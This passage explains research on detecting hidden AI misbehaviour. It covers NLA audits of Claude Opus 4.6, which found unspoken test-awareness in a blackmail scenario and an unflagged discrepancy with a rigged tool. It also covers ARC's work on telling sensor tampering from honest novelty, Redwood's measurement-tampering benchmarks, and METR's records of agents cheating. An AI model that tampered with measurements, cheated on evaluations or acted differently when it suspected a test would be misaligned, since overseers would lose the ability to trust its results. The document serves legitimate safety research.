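where h̄ is the average activation vector and E is the average over many inputs. Always guessing h̄ gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produces a squared error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Their NLAs reached values between 0.6 and 0.8.

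The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the explanations are readable, and in some early experiments the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. These steps kept the explanations readable, but the explanations started out as imitations of one model's guesses about another's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduced unknown biases.

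### Signs of an unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One simulated scenario tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But an NLA explanation of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

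This matters because the model might generally refuse to blackmail people, or it might have refused here because it represents the situation as a test. Only the first possibility is reassuring about how it would behave in a real situation. The explanation does not show which was the cause, since a model can suspect a test without the suspicion affecting its decision.

To measure how common such suspicions were, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated an explanation for each, and had a language model judge whether any of the explanations indicated awareness of an evaluation. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, though the model never expressed a suspicion in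 words. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations with users who had allowed training on their data.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements changed when the suspicion should have changed:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. Two of 50 coding sessions from real use also showed signs of awareness, but both were about designing evaluations.
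- They added a vector to the model's activations that represented being in a test, or subtracted it. Adding it raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Together, these checks are good evidence that the explanations carry information about suspicion, but they do not make the percentages a reliable measure of how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test. A transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 explanations does. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 explanations and its errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of transcripts that contained no suspicion. The method can also miss suspicion that the model openly expresses. On the blackmail test, awareness was more common in the model's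 written text than in the NLA explanations, apparently because few of the 50 random tokens came from the relevant part of a long response.

The audit also found a case in which Opus 4.6 gave a correct answer that did not come from the tool it was asked to use. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that earlier result. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much individual features contribute to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" from before the tool call outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

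Some explanations at the reported answer also referred to deception, but those at the preceding tokens did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. An investigator who read only an explanation that mentioned deception could have concluded that the model had planned it.

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs could help an AI auditor discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them. Even with NLAs, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time on a model known to have a hidden motive.

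### A plausible description can be wrong

An explanation can help the reconstructor without being true. If a passage is about Korea's Joseon dynasty, many of its activations will reflect this theme, so an explanation that mentions a Joseon king may lead to a good reconstruction even if the passage names no king. A false detail can identify the activation as well as a true one. Šekrst and Geld (2026) base their criticism on this distinction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains sufficient information, but not whether it describes the activation faithfully.

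*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much individual details matter by changing one claim at a time and reconstructing the activation again. Of 1,517 specific claims from an NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, only about 2% noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some dependencies. Still, paraphrasing an explanation did little harm to the reconstruction, while hiding its content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score seems to reflect the general topic more than the details.

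*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft paper, reached a similar result by comparing whole explanations. It used the reconstructor to judge which of two explanations matched an activation better. The correct explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a version with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is not clearly better than guessing. The false claims were about the conversation, so anyone could check them by reading it, but an investigator would have no such text for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

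Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found the same problem and looked for signs that a claim is reliable. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Anthropic therefore reads explanations mainly for recurring themes and tries to confirm its findings with other methods.

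One such method is to edit the explanation and see whether the model's output changes. Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and according to the explanation, it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with the related words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model produced the new rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the plan in the explanation affected the output, although the failures suggest that the explanation only partly captured the plan.

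More training does not necessarily make explanations more faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen proposes training the verbalizer to distinguish whole distributions of possible activations, which kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details in experiments on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models.

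### Contents and causes

Even a true description of an activation may not identify the pathway that led to an output. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether activation-reading tools help to predict the causes of behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names were a cause of the error.

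Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Access to NLA explanations did not improve the agent's predictions, and neither did access to sparse autoencoders or models trained to answer questions about activations. The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour, but they described the feature as causing the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

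This is a serious limitation for detecting unexpected pathways, because a pathway is a causal relationship. But it is not a complete refutation, because predicting the effect of a prompt edit is a different task from identifying an internal mechanism. The agent could also read the transcript, which may already have contained most of the useful clues.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a simpler test in which one output had two possible causes. They showed Qwen3 8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each correct answer, followed by a question with the square next to a wrong answer. If Qwen answered wrongly, they removed the square to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to determine the cause from an NLA explanation alone. The judge's performance improved early in the NLA's training and then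 plateaued, and giving the NLA activations from more layers and earlier tokens did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

NLAs did better at revealing information that the model had but could not report. Qwen3 8B usually identified an essay writer's native language or the period of an old book more accurately when Bazzani and Mossing gave it NLA explanations of its own activations instead of the text. NLAs may therefore be more useful to auditors for finding concealed knowledge than for learning why the model gave a particular answer.

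NLAs also take too much compute to replace probes or anomaly detectors for routine monitoring. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a group of tokens so one explanation could cover them all. This helped reveal that a model had made something up, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to recover, because the word was most visible at the start of the response and averaging diluted it.

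Some information may not be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model that cannot describe its own trigger, though other techniques can detect the trigger. An anomaly detector does not need a description, so it could still flag a triggered input that produced unusual activations or loss traces.

### Asking a model to report a disturbance

A model might be able to report on its own activations without a separate verbalizer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic developed a test of this called concept injection. Researchers first record the difference between a model's activations on a prompt about some concept, such as bread, and on neutral prompts. They add this vector, v, to the activations at one layer while the model processes an unrelated conversation:

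h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection. They tell the model that they may have injected a "thought" and ask whether it detects one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength.

Naming the injected concept is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread. Detecting the injection is harder to explain this way because, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out, a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

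In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested whether two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, could detect an injected concept and, separately, whether they could name it. They injected 821 concepts at various layers and strengths. Counting only coherent responses, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of trials at its best layer, and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple".

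Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 such trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. With no false alarms in 30 trials, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. A monitor that checked millions of conversations would need a much lower rate.

Injection can also make a model say "yes" to questions that have nothing to do with detecting it. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Even at a layer and strength where it distinguished the two, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of coherent responses. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model does detect injections to some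 extent, beyond its tendency to say "yes".

Two further experiments support the idea that models detect a disturbance without identifying it. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often if the injection was at later layers. When they let the injection continue, wrong guesses usually appeared about 12 words into the response, and correct ones often came later. Qwen seems to have first detected something unusual, then named the right concept only after the continuing injection had pushed its text toward it.

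*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives some evidence that models can access the content too. Its experiments removed the injection before asking the model which of nine concepts it had received, and the model's answers still contained information about the right one. But the experiments did not test whether the signal distinguishes a change in the activations from a change in the input. The paper cites other research in which models could not reliably tell the two apart.

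This ability is more like anomaly detection than a probe because it gives a general alarm but an unreliable description. Training can strengthen it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false positives, and identification of new concepts to 71.2%.

An injected concept differs from an unexpected pathway. In an injection, a researcher adds a vector that the network did not compute from its input, so the later layers receive activations that do not match the conversation. In an unexpected pathway, the network's own weights produce every activation from the input. If the pathway developed during training, the later layers could also have adapted to its results. For example, when the adding network retrieves a stored 801 instead of calculating it, the layers that read the result may work just as they do after an ordinary addition.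 A model that is excellent at noticing injected vectors could therefore still report nothing unusual in this case.

In the experiments, the model is also told that an injection is possible and asked about it directly, and it has no apparent reason to hide the answer. A scheming model might be able to recognise that it was following a different pathway, but the operators would have to rely on it to tell them.

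## Telling harmful deviations from harmless novelty

People often want AI systems to do things that nobody has done before, so a detector that flags every new pathway will flag some of the most useful ones. Vaniver argued in a comment on ARC's proposal that the important cases are typically like this. Suppose an AI designs a safe drug for a cancer that nobody can cure yet. The drug can't work for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with.

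Christiano replied that the patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy. The health itself can have a new cause. The normal reason would still hold if the new drug worked, but not if the AI had faked the footage. A useful detector would therefore have to accept a new cause of the patient's health but reject a new cause of the healthy appearance.

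### Three reasons for the same picture

ARC describes three ways for the diamond in the vault to appear safe:

1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond, so it is safe, so the camera shows it.
2. Someone tries to steal the diamond but a clever defence stops them, so it is safe, so the camera shows it.
3. Someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera, so the camera shows it.

Only the defence keeps the diamond safe, but both it and the tampering are new if nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case. A detector sensitive enough to flag the tampering may therefore flag the defence as equally suspicious. No choice of ε in ARC's rule would separate them, since both account for practically none of the behaviour on the trusted set.

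Christiano does not think the problem can be fixed with only one sensor. On this trusted set, "nobody tried to steal the diamond" and "the diamond is safe" are always true together, so we can't tell from the camera's readings which of them is the normal reason for the picture.

One could add failed thefts to the trusted set, but a later theft may not resemble any of them. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends nanobots to grab the diamond, when no trusted case involved nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could put this defence on the normal side and sensor tampering on the other.

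According to Matolcsi, the rest of ARC agreed that a detector based only on examples would probably raise false alarms in cases like this, but disagreed with him about how strange a case would have to be. He expected an alarm whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others expected alarms only for more outlandish events. He doubts that the disagreement means much, because nobody has an algorithm that could settle it.

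The experiments on quirky models give his worry some indirect support. Questions about smaller cities were enough to shift a model's activations away from those on trusted questions. But the detectors in those experiments measured the size of that shift, and a detector that checked explanations might be less sensitive to such changes.

### Where the causes of two readings meet

Christiano's proposed solution adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate normally agree because both respond to the diamond being safe, and they agree for the same reason after a clever defence. If a robber fakes both readings, they agree because the robber made them agree, whether or not the diamond is safe.

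The detector would look for this difference in four steps:

1. Explain why the camera and the plate so often both indicate an undisturbed diamond on the trusted set. Consider every partial explanation that covers nearly all of this agreement.
2. For a new input, keep only the partial explanations that also account for the camera reading and the plate reading separately.
3. Among those, find the one that accounts for the least agreement between the two readings on the new input.
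4. Flag the input if that explanation leaves the agreement unexplained.

Christiano describes this in terms of covariance, so the readings have to vary on the trusted set. If the owner sometimes takes the diamond out, the two readings change together, and the diamond's presence accounts for 99.9% of their covariance. The small probability that the predictor gives to tampering accounts for the other 0.1%. A partial explanation that may leave out up to 1% of the covariance can omit tampering's contribution but not the diamond's.

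After a clever defence, either reading can be explained only by the defence having kept the diamond safe, so step 2 requires the explanation to include the defence. Because the explanation must also include the diamond's effect on the covariance, it explains why the readings agree, and the detector does not flag the input.

After tampering, the explanation has to include the tampering's effects on the camera and on the plate, but it can still omit the tampering's contribution to the covariance between the two readings. It then explains each reading separately but not why they agree, so the detector flags the input.

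ARC suggests testing this idea in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. Small patterns called gliders move diagonally across the grid. In every trusted case, a sensor near one corner detects a glider, and a second sensor detects the same glider 200 steps later. In an anomalous case, the sensors give the same readings, but only because a different glider happens to reach the second sensor 200 steps after the first detection.

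*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a related test. A hypothetical investigator understands only the predictor's computation on trusted inputs. They examine how the predictor arrived at the first sensor's reading and try to deduce the second sensor's reading. If the computation goes through the familiar step for "the diamond is there", they can expect the second sensor to show a diamond too. If it takes an unfamiliar route, they have no basis for a guess. The test works only if the predictor uses one step for both sensors and uses that same step on trusted and unfamiliar inputs.

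Two sensors might not be enough to identify the diamond. If a thief leaves a replica that looks and weighs the same, both readings again have a common cause, the object on the plate, and a predictor might represent that object in the same way as the real diamond. Christiano expects the real world to have a far richer set of relationships than two sensors do. A hardness test, for example, might expose the replica. ARC mostly set the proposal aside until it understood explanations better, and Christiano was less confident in this strategy than in ARC's choice of research problem.

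### Removing part of a plan

Matolcsi describes another ARC proposal, which relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI carries out only half of an honest plan, it may fail to protect the diamond, but both sensors will still show that the diamond is gone. Half of a tampering plan, however, may fool only one of the sensors.

The proposal therefore uses the predictor to find out what the sensors would show if the AI left out some of its actions. If any subset of the actions leads to contradictory readings, the detector treats the whole plan as tampering. These four plans all lead to both sensors showing the diamond if the AI carries them out in full:

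| Full plan | Part removed | Predicted readings without that part |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the vault to keep a robber out | The lock | Both show an empty vault |
| Steal the diamond and fake both readings | Faking the plate reading | Only the camera shows a diamond |
| Steal the diamond and hire someone to fake both readings | The hiring | Both show an empty vault |
| Protect the diamond and both sensors from a robber who wants to fake the readings | Protecting the diamond and the camera | Only the camera shows a diamond |

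The test gives the right result for the lock and for the AI that fakes the readings itself. It misses the AI that hires someone to do the tampering, or builds another AI to do it, because removing that one action removes all the tampering at once. It falsely flags the honest AI in the last row, because the robber can now steal the diamond and fake one of the two readings.

One could answer the problem of hired help by removing parts of the explanation for why the plan works, rather than parts of the plan. For example, one could remove "the hired person will fake the plate reading" and keep "the hired person will fake the camera reading". Matolcsi never understood how this would work for honest plans. An explanation of why an ordinary defence succeeds may depend on gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted readings would still agree if that fact were removed. He says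 he may have misunderstood the proposal.

According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges the problem of the honest AI and has no solution. Roger and colleagues identify the same unsolved problem. Developers could train an AI to defend the sensors if a detector could distinguish defending them from tampering with them. If the detector confuses the two, training the AI to avoid being flagged might teach it to leave the sensors undefended.

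Matolcsi also notes that the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of actions, so a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion. He is less worried about this, because an efficient search could probably find a revealing subset without trying them all.

He is more troubled that the idea seems to have little to do with the rest of ARC's work. It looked to him as if ARC had added it later, after realizing that its original proposal could not handle unfamiliar situations. He still supports experiments that delete parts of an AI's plan, or add noise to its activations, to see whether contradictions appear. Neither experiment requires a theory of explanations.

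### Whether people can check the flags

How much a false alarm matters depends on whether anyone can recognise it as false. Jenner distinguishes "in-distribution" anomaly detection, where developers are content to flag any input outside the trusted distribution, from "off-distribution" detection, where the detector must classify some of those inputs as normal.

Jenner thinks in-distribution detection can already be useful, mainly against rare, high-stakes failures. If people can rule out tampering in any given case with enough effort, they might be able to build a trusted set broad enough to make flagging everything outside it practical.

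Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans a day, 10 of them are unfamiliar, and an expert can check a plan in two hours. Flagging all 10 creates 20 hours of work, after which the harmless ones can go ahead. If the experts can't tell which plans are harmless, spending more time won't help. They can either reject all 10 and lose every new idea among them, or accept all 10, including any that involve tampering.

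Developers can filter training data, one of the uses Johnston and colleagues have in mind, without deciding whether each flagged example is harmful. But discarding everything unfamiliar may remove the rare examples from which a model could learn something new.

Christiano makes a similar distinction. To catch a deceptive model, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people supervise the model there. The vault case is harder, because the detector's purpose is to judge plans that people can't evaluate.

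A detector that rejects some new mechanisms would not necessarily limit an AI to ordinary human solutions. Christiano points out that the AI could use a plan too complicated for anyone to understand, as long as the diamond still appeared on camera through the usual mechanism. How much freedom this would leave the AI depends on how its reasoning is organized.

For plans that people can't check, Jenner considers Christiano's two sensors more promising than hoping ordinary training will produce an honest answer, but is "far from confident" that they will work.

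### Redwood Research's tampering benchmarks

In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets to test whether detectors can generalize in this way. Each dataset has a trusted set, where several measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, where every measurement sometimes indicates success even though the desired outcome did not occur. The researchers call these cases fake positives and genuine successes real positives. The detector has to tell the two apart without any true labels from the untrusted set.

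| Dataset | Question | Measurements | How a fake positive arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after a short program runs? | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | The program removes the diamond and imitates its properties |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story make its target profit? | GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find in three checks | The AI plans to deceive the auditor |
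| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features that an editor adds if it does | Other conditions lead to similar edits |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of test cases | A faulty program passes every test |

Real positives in the untrusted set can also be unlike anything in the trusted set, so flagging whatever is new isn't enough. In the vault dataset, for example, the trusted programs use 29 action templates, and the untrusted programs use those 29 plus 76 others.

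The most successful method, probing for evidence of tampering, trains a language model to predict the measurements, then trains a probe on the model's activations to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering. If successful tampering produces similar activations, the probe should also detect it when every measurement looks good. The method relies on tampering being fragile, but it doesn't require removing parts of a plan because the data already contain failed attempts.

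Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that the probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on the vault programs and 0.86 on the stories. On text properties, it beat simple baselines but scored well below a probe trained on the true labels. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines.

These results fit the idea that detection depends on traces of failed tampering. On text properties and function correctness, disagreement between measurements is not strong evidence of tampering. In a program, for example, an honest mistake can make one test fail without affecting the others. But the function correctness dataset was also difficult because the model predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, so its activations may not have contained much information about whether the program was correct.

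Another method, "dirtiness probing", is closer to ordinary anomaly detection. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, both real and fake, in the hope that the fake ones will look less like the trusted positives than the real ones do. It beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, stories and text properties, though on the stories it did worse than probing for evidence of tampering. This suggests that tampering tended to look stranger than harmless novelty in those three datasets. But researchers designed both the tampering and the novelty, and a real AI's best new ideas might look stranger than its tampering.

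The vault's test set also leaves out cases in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without the diamond. These cases made up half of the generated data. Roger and colleagues excluded them because either a diamond detector or a tampering detector could remove the incentive to tamper. The test therefore doesn't show how a detector would treat harmless tampering.

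*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* expresses optimism about tasks with concrete, short-term outcomes. An AI that runs a power plant might buy electricity and resell it, or hack the meters, but people could install many independent instruments to measure what the plant produces. Research is harder to measure, particularly if people can recognise good work only after someone has solved the whole problem. Even perfect detection of tampering would not reveal that an AI was deliberately avoiding useful research.

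Redwood later compared the task with weak-to-strong generalization, training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that work on detecting tampering is more likely to succeed than work on the general problem, though a general solution would be more valuable.

Few researchers used the benchmarks at first. In 2025, Daniels and colleagues applied a method called ACE to the vault programs and stories. ACE trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted set but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted inputs. Ideally, one learns whether the measurements look good and the other whether the diamond is there. ACE doesn't use the measurements from the untrusted set, so it could be useful against an AI whose tampering never visibly fails.

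The probe for evidence of tampering still did best, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 0.961. Daniels and colleagues suspect that these are higher than Redwood's figures because of small differences between the underlying models, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vault programs. It did worse than the probe on the stories, but substantially better than the simple baselines.

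ACE's main weakness is that the two classifiers may disagree about something irrelevant, and unfamiliar but harmless inputs give them many opportunities to do so. Daniels and colleagues also set ACE to expect disagreement on at least 10% of untrusted inputs, and about 10% of those inputs were fake positives. They propose a way to estimate this setting from unlabelled data, but a developer who set it badly could get worse results.

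METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides more natural examples in *MALT* (2025), a dataset of 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research problems. Some of the agents cheated because METR had told them to, and others cheated without being told to. METR found the uninstructed cases by looking for anomalous scores, searching for keywords and reading the records. This search would probably have missed an agent that cheated its way to a plausible score and left nothing suspicious in its text, so the dataset may contain few examples of the tampering that is hardest to detect.

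## Whether two different pathways can always be told apart

Every detector discussed so far relies on the assumption that if a network can reach the same output in two ways, a feasible computation can determine which one it used. ARC hopes this is true in general. It conjectures that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently, though the conjecture still has no precise statement. In a late 2022 post for ARC, Christiano looked for possible counterexamples, and the best one he found comes from number theory.

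### Why 561 passes a test for primes

The Fermat test checks whether a whole number *n* is prime. It raises a random whole number *a*, smaller than *n*, to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. A computer can do this quickly by repeated squaring, even if *n* has hundreds of digits. Searching for a factor by trial division would be far too slow, since a 300-digit number could require around 10¹⁵⁰ divisions.

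A prime passes for every choice of a, while most other numbers soon fail. For example, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 when divided by 15, so 15 fails with a = 2. But a few non-primes, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

The smallest of them is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If p is a prime that does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, and so does a raised to any multiple of p − 1. For 3, 11 and 17, the values of p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16. All three divide 560:

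560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each of the three primes, and multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder. (If one of the primes divides a, both remainders are 0.) Since 3, 11 and 17 all divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, their product 561 does too, and 561 passes.

A number n passes the test for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test therefore gives the same result for 561 as for a prime, but for different reasons.

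Carmichael numbers are rare. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only 7 Carmichael numbers, so someone who tests random numbers could easily mistake passing the Fermat test for being prime. Christiano worries about an AI that searches for a number that passes and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In an extreme case, the AI might look for a multiple of 3 that is larger than 3 and passes for every a, and then every number it finds will be a Carmichael number.

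### A stronger test

The Miller–Rabin test can distinguish 561 from a prime. Suppose n is odd and aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Then the remainder of a⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² is a square root of 1, meaning that its square also leaves a remainder of 1. If n is prime, the only such roots are 1 and n − 1, so any other root proves that n is not prime. If the root is 1 and the exponent is still even, the test halves the exponent and repeats the check.

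Here is the test with a = 2 for 561 and for 563, which is prime:

| Power of 2 | Remainder for n = 563 | Remainder for n = 561 |
|---|---:|---:|
| n − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (n − 1)/2 | 562 | 1 |
| (n − 1)/4 | – | 67 |

For 563, the first root is 562, which is n − 1, as it should be for a prime. For 561, the first root is 1 and the next is 67. The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 that a prime could not have. Only 10 of the 560 possible values of a fail to show that 561 is composite, so a random choice works about 98% of the time.

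A computer running the Fermat test may already have calculated the 67, because one standard way to work out 2⁵⁶¹ by repeated squaring goes through 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, whose remainders are 67 and 1. The evidence is then among the intermediate values, but the Fermat test uses only the final one. A detector that measured distances between intermediate values would probably miss it, because 67 is not unusual in itself. The detector would need to learn that when n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 are 1 and n − 1. One could discover this pattern by studying enough primes, but nothing in the Fermat test indicates that this is the pattern to look for.

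Christiano sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one automatically. People had the Fermat test for many years before they found a robust alternative, which he dates to the 1970s. Finding one automatically, without using any facts about numbers, would have meant discovering something fundamental that people had long missed.

He does suggest that such a method might describe the stronger test by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and giving an instruction such as "randomize these parts". If this description needed fewer parameters than the Fermat test, finding it might be no harder than finding the Fermat test was.

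This seems most plausible to him for a randomized version of the AKS test, which replaces the number a with a + X, where X is an unspecified quantity. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ once one drops all multiples of n. For n = 3 and a = 1, the expansion is 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, which reduces to 1 + X³. For n = 4, it is 1 + 4X + 6X² + 4X³ + X⁴, which leaves an extra term, 2X². Large expansions have too many terms to check, so the test sets Xʳ = 1 for some small r to keep the calculation short. Even a compact description of this stronger test would not settle the question, since gradient descent might still learn the Fermat test more easily.

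### The analogy with tampering

In the vault example, the predictor's forecast that the camera will show a diamond corresponds to the Fermat test, a safe diamond to a prime, and tampering to a Carmichael number. If the predictor's calculation, like the Fermat test, cannot distinguish the two cases, it will correctly forecast the same footage for both. An AI that searches for actions with good forecasts may then choose tampering, particularly if tampering is easier than protecting the diamond.

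The original reason for hope was that the predictor must account for tampering somewhere to predict the footage. The Fermat test shows how this could be true and still not help, because the factors of 561 determine the test's result but the test never computes them. A predictor like this would contain no usable signal of whether the diamond was there, so no training could make it answer that question honestly.

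Christiano calls the situation extremely weird, because a capable AI could disempower people without in any sense "knowing" that it was doing so. He wants to prevent this even though one could argue that it isn't a failure of alignment, since the AI isn't concealing anything. He thinks "knowledge" is too vague a concept to justify setting the problem aside.

The analogy's main weakness is that good primality tests exist, so its two mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. Christiano had no example of a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell them apart. Being prime may also be too simple a property to stand in for a safe diamond. ARC suggests that primality lacks interesting internal structure and is more like a raw fact, whereas a diamond has a weight, a hardness and a position, all of which affect other things. A predictor that models these relationships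 might have to represent the diamond in order to predict the footage.

A calculation can still depend on structure that does not appear in it. Christiano's other example is matching, such as assigning workers to jobs they can do. To find out whether a complete assignment exists, one can write the possible pairings as a table of numbers and calculate its determinant, a single number. The calculation does not show which worker should do which job.

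In late 2022, Christiano guessed that there was about a 20% chance that a general claim of distinguishability is both true and sufficient to rule out tampering. The remaining 80% includes the possibility that the claim is true but does not rule out tampering. He was sceptical mainly because the claim applies to every possible circuit, so it would have consequences for number theory and dynamical systems as well as neural networks. The lack of a counterexample was only weak evidence for the claim, since it is hard to look for one when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms". He also saw a risk that people would adjust the definition to exclude awkward examples. He still considered 20% high enough to make the question a priority.

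### What later theory adds

No proof of the conjecture or clear counterexample to it appears to have been published since. The nearest later result is in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which analyses a game between an attacker who inserts a backdoor and a defender who tries to detect it. The attacker chooses a function f that outputs 0 or 1. A trigger x\* is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a second function f\* that differs from f on x\* but agrees with it on nearly all other inputs. The defender receives a full description of either f, with a random input, or f\*, with the trigger, and has to say which pair it is. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could also swap the roles of f and f\*, and no defender would do better than guessing.

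With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with high confidence if f\* differs from f on a small enough share of inputs. One way is to train several new models on the function's outputs and check whether most of them agree with the function on the suspicious input. But if the functions can be any Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, a defender limited to polynomial time does barely better than chance. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, including that a program can scramble circuits so well that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour.

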